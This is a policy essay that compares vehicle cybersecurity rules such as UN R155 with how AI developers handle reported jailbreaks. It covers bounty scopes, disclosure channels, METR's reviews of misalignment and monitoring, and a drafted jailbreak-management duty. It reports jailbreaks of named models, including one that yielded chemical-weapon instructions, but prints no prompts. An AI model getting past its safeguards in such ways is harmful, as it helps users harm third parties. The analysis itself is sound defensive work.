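# What Vehicle Cybersecurity Regulation Suggests for Handling Disclosed AI Model Vulnerabilities

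## Connected cars, AI jailbreaks and the rules that apply to each

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation is the law and official guidance on how carmakers protect vehicles from hacking and what they must do when someone finds a vulnerability. Most of it is recent. Two United Nations regulations, one on security and one on software updates, date from 2020, and governments in Europe and Asia have been phasing them in since 2022. Researchers now report similar weaknesses, called jailbreaks, to companies that run large AI models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. AI companies have far fewer rules to follow than carmakers when they receive such a report.

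### What makes a car connected

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. Each controls a part of the car, such as the brakes, engine, airbags or door locks, and they exchange messages over a network inside the vehicle. According to Forensic's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles* (2020), cars at the time could hold up to 150 of these units and about 100 million lines of code.

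The car is connected if that network also has links to the outside. A built-in mobile connection reaches the carmaker's servers, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth reach the driver's phone, a satellite receiver picks up the car's position, and the key works by radio. When an owner unlocks the car from an app, the command typically goes to the carmaker's server first and from there to the car. The same route can carry an over-the-air update, which is a software update delivered wirelessly. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that one American mobile network, AT&T's, had an estimated 32 million connected vehicles by early 2019.

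*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, is the vehicle cybersecurity rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. An annex to R155 lists ways to attack a vehicle, and carmakers have to consider the whole list when they assess risk. Attackers can break into the carmaker's servers, forge messages on a wireless link, plant false software in an update or plug an infected device into the USB port. They can also trick an owner or a mechanic into loading the malware for them.

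Attackers have different goals. Someone who alters brake settings or the threshold at which an airbag deploys can injure people. Others want to obtain the owner's payment details and location, open the cargo door on command, or lower the odometer reading.

Breaking into a car by force affects only that car, but a flaw in a server, or in a digital key that many vehicles share, can expose all of them at once. NHTSA therefore recommends that a credential taken from one vehicle not give access to others. The average vehicle also stays on the road for more than a decade, so an unfixed flaw can remain after the carmaker has lost interest in the model.

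### How developers protect a hosted AI model, and what a jailbreak does

The best-known AI models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and users send them requests over the internet. The exception is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take those parameters back once they have been downloaded.

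A developer that hosts its model can put several safeguards around it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests the developer considers dangerous. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Access controls determine who may use which version of the model. Monitoring reviews past use for patterns of misuse that the other safeguards missed.

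Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case of tightening safeguards after a reported jailbreak. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had lighter safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to let through only requests that looked very clearly safe. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, blocked a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, so users encountered false alarms. After the reported jailbreak, Anthropic added a stricter classifier and acknowledged that programmers would trigger it more often during routine debugging.

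A jailbreak uses the wording of a prompt to get past these safeguards without changing them. In most car hacks, by contrast, the attacker changes software or steals a key. The closest equivalent in cars is probably interference with sensors. NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider false satellite signals, doctored road signs and inputs that fool a car's machine-learning systems. In each case, the software runs as built but still does the wrong thing.

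A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a universal jailbreak may carry over between unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which obtains only material within the safety margin that the company never considered very dangerous. People who agree that a model has been jailbroken can therefore still disagree about whether the incident is serious.

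A model learns where to refuse from examples, and CNAS argues that a boundary learned this way will always have gaps. Anthropic also thinks full robustness against jailbreaks is probably impossible. In January 2026, Anthropic's defences held out against universal jailbreaks through more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. But in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one for longer automated tasks within days, although Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal one.

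### Terms for reporting a flaw

Both industries take their vocabulary from computer security, where a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The definition in R155 includes weaknesses in a mitigation (any measure that reduces risk) as well as in the thing it protects. This definition was not written for AI but fits it fairly well. A model's safeguards are mitigations, a gap in them is a vulnerability, and a jailbreak is the means of exploiting it.

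A person who discovers a vulnerability can publish it immediately, sell it, keep quiet or tell the maker. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The embargo is the agreed period of secrecy before publication. Researchers and makers often argue about its length, because makers nearly always want more time and users remain exposed until the flaw is fixed.

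Companies can encourage people to report flaws by offering bug bounties and safe harbour. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, and CNAS counts bounties among the defences that AI developers already use. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. Researchers care about it because their work closely resembles a real attack. Someone testing a car's defences has to break into a car, and someone testing a model's safeguards has to ask for output that the developer forbids, usually from an account that the developer can close.

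### Type approval and self-certification

Governments have two main ways of making sure a new car meets the rules, and they differ in when an official first looks at the car.

Type approval is official permission, given before sale, for a vehicle model that meets the regulations. For cybersecurity, the manufacturer must first show the authority that it has a working cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risk. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle. The companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), requires a software update management system (SUMS), the processes for preparing, checking, delivering and recording software updates.

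This is unusual for vehicle regulation because a management system produces mostly documents rather than a measurement such as a stopping distance in a brake test. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the agency, Britain's approval authority, audits manufacturers by reading their submissions and interviewing the people involved. Countries that apply the UN rules also recognise each other's approvals. Each authority must upload every R155 approval to a shared UN database within 14 days, and other governments can study it there and dispute it.

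The United States has no such step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they must use reasonable care in doing so, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). NHTSA approves nothing in advance, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. It defended this arrangement in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) on the grounds that it avoids the cost and delay of government testing and brings new safety technology to market sooner.

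Self-certification is backed by recalls, formal campaigns in which a manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and fixes it free of charge, sometimes with a software update. A manufacturer that fails to notify owners or NHTSA of a defect risks substantial civil penalties. The duty to recall also covers equipment that no federal standard addresses. This matters for cybersecurity because NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. A car radio with a security flaw may break no standard and still lead to a recall, as one did in 2015 after researchers took remote control of a Jeep.

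American AI companies are regulated more like American carmakers than European ones. They decide when a model is ready, and government testers may see it beforehand by agreement. Unlike those carmakers, however, they have no recall law that covers jailbreaks. In June 2026, US officials responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with export controls, which, according to CNAS, no one had previously applied to an AI model.

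### Where and when R155 and R156 apply

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted both regulations on 24 June 2020, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2020). They entered into force in January 2021; the official text of R156, in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), gives the date as 22 January. *New rules for securing cyberattacks in connected vehicles* (2020), from the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, reports that 53 countries were behind the agreement, not including the United States.

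After the UN rules entered into force, each government chose when to start requiring the new approvals. Carmakers could keep selling cars without them until those dates, which range from 2022 to 2029. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists the EU's dates for mass-produced vehicles. JAPIA (2022), the Japanese parts makers' association, gives Japan's dates, and the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* gives Great Britain's. South Korea wrote its own law modeled on the UN rules, and The Korea Herald (2026) reports its dates.

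| Market | New vehicle types | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| EU, R155 | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024: existing types |
| EU, R156 | 6 July 2022 if the maker's updates change approved characteristics of cars already registered; otherwise 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026: new complete vehicles whose makers issue such updates. 7 July 2029: new completed vehicles |
| Japan, both rules | July 2022, for models with over-the-air updates | July 2024: all models already on sale |
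| Great Britain, both rules | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027: all complete and incomplete vehicles. Completed vehicles: 1 June 2028 (R155) and 7 July 2029 (R156) |
| South Korea, national law | August 2025 | August 2027: types already in production |

A "completed" vehicle is one that a second company finishes, for example by building a body on a chassis it bought. These vehicles get extra time nearly everywhere, because the second company may alter systems that the original maker secured.

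Great Britain was late to adopt these rules. The government proposed to start on 1 February 2026 but moved the date to 1 June after manufacturers said that firms seeking their first approval could not be ready. Of the 30 respondents, 24 agreed that the rules should bind passenger cars. The prevailing view was that most carmakers sell abroad and so either comply already or know what compliance takes. Vehicles made in the smallest production runs and individually approved vehicles remain exempt. The legislation, Statutory Instrument 2025 No. 1110, took effect on 13 November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

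China has its own standards, which are similar to the UN rules. The Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), numbered GB 44495-2024, is the counterpart of R155, and GB 44496-2024 is the counterpart of R156. Both became mandatory on 1 January 2026. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them as developed independently but influenced by the UN rules. Like R155, the Chinese cybersecurity standard requires a CSMS that covers development, production and post-production, but it is more specific in places. For example, a tester scans the car's externally connected systems for high-risk vulnerabilities that a recognised Chinese database published at least six months earlier, and the car fails if the maker has neither fixed nor mitigated them.

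The UN rules are still changing. In 2020 R155 covered cars, vans, trucks and buses, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and light four-wheelers with advanced automation. The text in force since 10 January 2025 also covers motorcycles, and light four-wheelers at any level of automation, provided they have at least one electronic control unit. Governments are now debating which authorities should check manufacturers and their vehicles. Germany proposed in March 2026 that one authority should issue both the CSMS certificate and the type approval, after a case in which two authorities had done so, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle rules. The documents show that Britain objected in April that this would cause great trouble for manufacturers that deal with several authorities. By May the two countries, with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands,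 had put forward a joint proposal on the requirements for approval authorities.

### Which of the carmakers' duties would help

A carmaker that learns of a hack works within a framework of approvals, audits and recall law that varies by market. An AI company that learns of a jailbreak relies much more on its own policies. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments had none for when to step in. It called for regulation that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. CNAS wants a standing government process for jailbreak reports. Carmakers and their regulators have already had to settle many of the same questions, so it is reasonable to ask which of the carmakers' duties would also be useful for AI companies.

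The approach used for vehicles probably suits AI models only in part. Car owners may ignore a recall notice for years. An AI developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, but can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A hacked car mainly endangers the people in and around it, while a jailbroken model may help its user harm people who have no connection to it.

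The comparison has to go duty by duty, and a reported flaw takes a company through roughly the same steps in either industry:

1. setting up a security management system before any report arrives;
2. receiving the report and agreeing when the finder may publish;
3. judging how serious the flaw is;
4. telling other affected companies and the authorities;
5. making, testing and shipping a fix;
6. dealing with the cars or models that the fix cannot reach;
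7. recalling the car or withdrawing the model, if nothing less will do.

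## Setting up a security management system before reports arrive

Under R155, a carmaker's duties begin before anyone reports a flaw. The company normally needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS) before it can get approval for a vehicle type. R155 defines a vehicle type by the manufacturer's name for it and the main features of its electronics and outside connections.

### The processes a carmaker must have

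Paragraph 7.2.2.2 of UNECE's text lists the contents of a CSMS. The carmaker needs processes for:

1. managing cyber security inside the company;
2. identifying risks to its vehicle types, starting from the threats in the regulation's annex;
3. assessing, categorising and treating those risks;
4. checking that it is managing them appropriately;
5. testing the security of each vehicle type;
6. keeping the risk assessment current;
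7. monitoring for attacks and vulnerabilities, responding to them, and checking whether existing protections still work against new ones;
8. providing data that helps investigators analyse an attack, whether or not it succeeded.

R155 leaves the design of these processes to the carmaker. It sets no staffing level or minimum number of testing hours, and its only deadline for dealing with a vulnerability that needs a response is a "reasonable timeframe".

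Monitoring must be continual and include cars already on the road. The carmaker must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy. But paragraph 7.2 does not mention a contact point for outside researchers, so a company could read it as requiring little more than watching its own data.

These duties cover development, production and a post-production phase that ends only when no vehicle of the type is still running, which could take decades for a popular car. Regulators have not fully worked out what this means in law. GlobalAutoRegs lists a working paper with a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on which authority is responsible for them.

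Suppliers make many of a car's electronic control units, but R155 puts the duty on the carmaker. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 requires the carmaker to show how its CSMS manages dependence on suppliers, service providers and subsidiary organisations. In practice, carmakers manage this through contracts. Even if a supplier claims that its designs are secret, it or the carmaker must give the authority enough information to do the checks, and the authority must keep that information confidential.

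ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, provides much of the detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers R155's requirements to map closely to the standard. R155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know, so a carmaker may follow another method if it can justify the choice.

The standard adds a sequence of engineering steps, each of which produces a document. A project team writes a security plan, analyses threats, derives security requirements from them, and finishes with a written argument that the product is secure enough. The carmaker and supplier agree in writing who does which part. After sale, the company gathers security information from inside and outside the company, including from researchers, and decides which items reveal a real weakness in its products. The standard also covers the end of security support. It does not prescribe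 any particular technology.

### The risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type

A certified manufacturer must still show that each vehicle type is secure. Paragraph 7.3 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the vehicle's parts, their interactions, and their links to external systems such as the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle with proportionate measures. The annex pairs threats with mitigations, and if a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. The manufacturer must test the measures before approval. The vehicle type also needs ways to detect and prevent attacks and to preserve evidence of them.

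The authority, or a technical service working for it, first checks the documents, then tests a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has installed the measures it described. Paragraph 5.1.2 lets the authority test by sampling, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high, and the manufacturer may take part.

The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment left out threats listed in the annex, if the protections are disproportionate to the risks, or if the manufacturer tested too little. It must also refuse if it lacks the information to judge, so a manufacturer gains nothing by withholding an unfavorable document.

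Carmakers must keep the records available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. If someone reports a flaw in an old car model, investigators can look up what the carmaker knew about that risk and why it chose the protection it did. AI developers would benefit from keeping similar records, because the people who tuned a model's safeguards may have moved to another project by the time someone reports a jailbreak.

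### Certificates and disagreements between authorities

A CSMS certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority may check at any time that the company still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not. The company must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority then decides whether to run new checks.

Losing the certificate puts the company's sales at risk. Under paragraph 6.11, expiry or withdrawal counts as a modification of the approval for every vehicle type that relied on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw those approvals.

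Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a carmaker could be tempted to apply to the most lenient authority. Paragraph 5.3 is meant to prevent this by requiring an authority to upload its method to the shared UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under that method. The upload must include the minimum performance the authority expects for each requirement. Italy's transport ministry, for example, wrote up its methods for applying UNECE's regulation in July 2022, with separate workflows for the certificate and the vehicle type.

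Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authority that uploaded the method cannot take their comments into account, the authorities discuss it further, and a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. The process is slow, but it lets regulators compare standards of checking before a weak one spreads. Outside reviewers of AI models have no similar process, and each chooses their own methods.

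### Whether R155 has made cars safer

The clearest effect of R155 so far is that carmakers stopped selling some older models. The EU extended the rule to existing vehicle types in July 2024. Porsche ended EU sales of the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 that year, and Volkswagen stopped selling the Up and the T6.1 van around the same time. Their electronics predated the rule, and redesigning the electronics for models near the end of production would have cost too much.

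Carmakers dropped models even though R155 made allowances for older designs. For types first approved before 1 July 2024, a carmaker that could not have developed the vehicle under a CSMS only had to show that it had adequately considered cyber security. It could also replace a listed mitigation that was technically infeasible. The withdrawals suggest that the rule imposes real costs. They are weaker evidence about its effect on safety, because Porsche kept selling the petrol Macan outside the EU and the cars already on European roads stayed there.

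Attack figures also cannot yet show whether R155 has reduced successful attacks. Security companies publish yearly counts of automotive incidents, but these include cars of every age and depend on what researchers and victims choose to make public. Better monitoring, which R155 requires, would raise the count. A fair test would compare approved and unapproved cars of similar age and value, and probably need data from insurers and carmakers.

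Critics also object that the authorities mostly audit paperwork, so a company with good technical writers might do well even if its engineers are mediocre. Authorities test vehicles too, but the test in paragraph 5.1.2 establishes only that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. If the manufacturer's risk assessment underrated a threat, a sample that concentrates on high-rated risks may miss it. China's standard relies less on the manufacturer's own account because it includes a scan for known vulnerabilities.

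R155's aim is more modest than guaranteeing secure cars, which weakens these objections. It requires a company to have defined responsibilities, a current risk assessment and usable logs before a problem arises, and an audit can check for those reasonably well.

### What AI developers must have in place

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk. Only California's law, SB 53, already applies, and since January 2026 it has required them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reports in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety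 Law* (2026) that the Act's definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two laws.

Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as a first in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies the audit to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The audits and the duty to have a framework start in 2028. The auditor must have experience with people who know frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not tie payment to the result.

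The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days.

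This resembles the audit of a CSMS. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, mostly by confirming that the developer has a framework covering the required topics and follows it. But there are two large gaps: the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the auditor is not required to test the safeguards. R155's authorities at least have a common list of threats and a sample vehicle to test.

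The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also fits jailbreaks poorly. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a jailbreak that helps a human hacker may fall outside the definition.

A framework that a company writes for itself can also leave things out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility.

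The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. Signatories commit to a safety and security framework, which they share with the European Commission's AI Office, and to safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code is closer to R155 than the American laws are because a public authority sees the framework and can question it.

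ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on AI security, is the closest AI equivalent of ISO/SAE 21434. Its 13 principles cover a model from design to disposal, and its provisions include a published vulnerability disclosure policy and an incident management plan. Like ISO/SAE 21434, it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. The reviews concern dangers from the models' own behaviour and from automated research, not jailbreaks, but they show how much an outsider can learn from a developer's documents.

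Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

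The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish whether Anthropic's internal report was complete. They worked from that document alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had omitted a failed test, they would have had little chance of noticing. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither.

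Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Greater access allowed METR to disagree more specifically. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

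The public has to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and tell readers which important evidence was missing.

Vehicle approval also relies on confidential documents. The main difference is that an approval authority must refuse approval if it receives too little information, while METR can only publish its doubts and Anthropic can carry on as before.

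### A draft duty for jailbreaks

A duty modelled on R155 could use much of the regulation's structure. For a developer of a highly capable model, it might read as follows:

1. **Coverage.** The developer shall maintain a jailbreak management system for each model, from development until nobody can use the model through its service.
2. **Responsibility.** The developer shall name a senior person who answers for the system and has the power to change safeguards or restrict access.
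3. **Risk assessment.** Before release, the developer shall record which harmful uses its safeguards are meant to block, and shall consider every type of jailbreak on a common list. It shall keep this assessment current.
4. **Safeguards.** The developer shall adopt safeguards in proportion to each risk and record which safeguard addresses which risk.
5. **Testing.** The developer shall test the safeguards before release, including for universal jailbreaks, and shall keep the results.
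6. **Monitoring.** The developer shall monitor continually for jailbreaks and keep enough data to investigate one, while respecting users' privacy.
7. **Other companies.** The developer shall agree in writing with cloud providers, and with companies that build on its model, who acts on a report.
8. **Response.** The developer shall have a public contact point for reports and shall mitigate serious jailbreaks within a reasonable time.
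9. **Changes.** The developer shall log every change to its safeguards. It shall test any change that loosens them before putting it into effect.
10. **Outside checks.** An independent body shall inspect the records every year and test a sample of the safeguards itself. It shall refuse a certificate if the developer gives it too little information.

The common list in clause 3 would take the place of R155's annex. The annex describes attacks only in general terms, and an AI list could do the same to avoid publishing working jailbreaks, which would be reckless. Someone would have to update the list often. It could never be complete, so the clause leaves out R155's word "exhaustive".

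Clause 4 requires proportionate safeguards because no developer can guarantee that a model will resist every jailbreak. A duty to prevent all jailbreaks would immediately put every developer in breach. It would also push developers towards blocking harmless requests, making models less useful to users.

Clause 8 adds the contact point that R155 leaves out. The sampling test in Clause 10 comes from R155, and the yearly interval comes from Illinois. The testing body should choose some of the targets itself so that it does not rely only on the developer's view of which risks are high.

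Open-weight models need a different version of clause 1. Their developers can do the risk assessment and testing before releasing a model but have no service to monitor afterwards, so the checks before release matter more.

### How the draft would work without type approval

Most governments do not approve AI models before sale, though China requires many public AI services to register first. Without pre-sale approval, a certificate has much less force. Under the Illinois Senate's text, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, and it would be a far smaller share for the largest developers. An adverse audit would not by itself stop a developer from offering a model.

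Governments could also make the certificate matter by buying only from certified developers or by setting fines in proportion to revenue. Business customers could ask for the certificate in their contracts. These measures are weaker than a ban on sale, but they need no new authority to examine every model.

Approval before sale would also probably do less for jailbreaks than it does for cars. The UK AI Security Institute found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. A model that passes a test on Monday could fail against a new prompt on Tuesday, even if the model hasn't changed. R155's certificate for the company's processes is probably more useful to copy than its approval of the vehicle, because the certificate covers how the company responds when a new attack works.

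This certificate covers the company's processes, and a good process for handling reports can outlast several models, so the speed of change is a smaller problem than it first appears. Three years still seems too long, because an AI company's products, staff and safeguards can all change within a year, so the draft includes a yearly check.

Approval of each version would be much harder to copy for AI models. R155 requires a carmaker to notify the authority of every modification that affects a vehicle type's cyber security performance, and the authority may then order a further assessment. Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of releasing it. If an official had to examine such a change first, users of the old safeguards would be exposed for longer. Outside review is slow even when the developer cooperates. METR published its findings on the models of 15 July about sixteen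 weeks later.

Clause 9 therefore lets a developer tighten safeguards at once and explain the change afterwards, but requires a test before any loosening. Some changes will tighten safeguards in some respects and loosen them in others, such as replacing a broad classifier with a more precise one, and the developer should test those first as well. The auditor can later pick entries from the log and ask for the evidence behind them. A new model would need its own risk assessment and a full round of tests, much as a new vehicle type does.

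## Receiving reports and agreeing when findings may be published

Outsiders find many of the flaws that a company's own tests miss. Whether they report these flaws depends partly on where a report goes, whether the company accepts the finding as a flaw, whether they risk a lawsuit or a closed account, what the company pays, and when they may publish. Carmakers have argued with researchers over these terms for more than a decade, once in the English High Court. AI developers have mostly settled them for ordinary security flaws, but not for jailbreaks.

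### Who may report, and to whom

R155 does not require carmakers to have a public channel for reports, but NHTSA's 2022 guidance encourages companies in the car industry to adopt a vulnerability reporting policy. Each company writes its own terms, which tell outside researchers how to report a flaw and how the company will deal with them.

Many AI companies have no disclosure policy either. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no established disclosure policy, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They compared the policies' current wording and past changes with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic papers, and concluded that companies may be addressing AI flaws later than researchers do and after the flaws have caused real incidents.

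Piao and colleagues collected 168 policies and sorted all 264 companies into three groups. Forty-six companies explicitly welcomed reports of AI vulnerabilities, and 115 had policies that did not mention them. The other 103 either excluded AI vulnerabilities or, probably in most cases, had no reporting channel. The study gives a small startup the same weight as OpenAI, so it describes the industry's habits better than those of the few companies whose models could do the most harm.

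*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares what 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases accept and ask for. Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

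The forms also varied in length. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the one from MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. Finders prefer short forms, but to reproduce a jailbreak, a developer needs to know the model version and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, which asks follow-up questions only when relevant and can send one report to several companies.

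An easy reporting form also attracts bad reports. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026), Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Channels for reporting jailbreaks are probably at least as exposed to this problem, because AI can write a plausible report in seconds, but someone at the company has to run the prompts and judge whether the answers are really dangerous. To limit such reports, Anthropic requires a working demonstration in its public bug bounty and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

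An address is also of little use if nobody replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every report seriously.

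Anthropic faces a similar complaint. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher reported two jailbreaks of its Claude models, and Anthropic marked them resolved. He later found that one still worked with the same prompts, and says nobody answered his messages. This account is second-hand and gives only one side, so we can't tell from it what went wrong. A company could prevent most such disputes with little effort by telling the finder what it changed and inviting a retest.

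### What counts as a flaw

Most of the large developers run bounties for security flaws but exclude jailbreaks, partly because they designed these programmes around attacks on other users. If a flaw lets an attacker read a stranger's messages, there is an obvious victim and usually some faulty code to correct. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot sees the output themselves, and any victim is outside the service. Microsoft's AI bounty terms in late 2024 excluded prompt attacks that generate content shown only to the attacker, which is sensible for rude answers but not for instructions on making a weapon.

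Google has given the fullest reasons for excluding jailbreaks. It opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, and sends people with concerns about a model's answers to the feedback buttons inside the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, which takes a long time. SecurityWeek reports in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* that Google also considers a reward programme the wrong format for such problems, because the programme exists to promptly reward people who find security and abuse flaws. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers that people could already find online.

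The argument about recorded details works well for a single bad answer, but less well for a universal jailbreak, where the company needs to understand the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons and could label an answer as unsafe, but had nowhere to describe how they had obtained it. They got no receipt and could not track their report. They also dispute that fixes must take long, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Google could keep jailbreaks out of its bounty programme and still give researchers an address for reporting serious ones.

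OpenAI handles reports through several programmes. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse that is not a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers, the identifiers that the security industry uses to track known flaws, also excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). A jailbreak of an OpenAI model therefore gets no entry in the public list where other companies would look for it.

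The main private programme concerns biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary bounty continuous, starting with GPT-5.6 and extending to later frontier models. OpenAI tells accepted researchers when the scope changes. The standard for success is high. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), required a single prompt that would get all ten biological and chemical questions answered from a clean chat. A researcher who gets only one dangerous answer has still found a flaw worth fixing, but may receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

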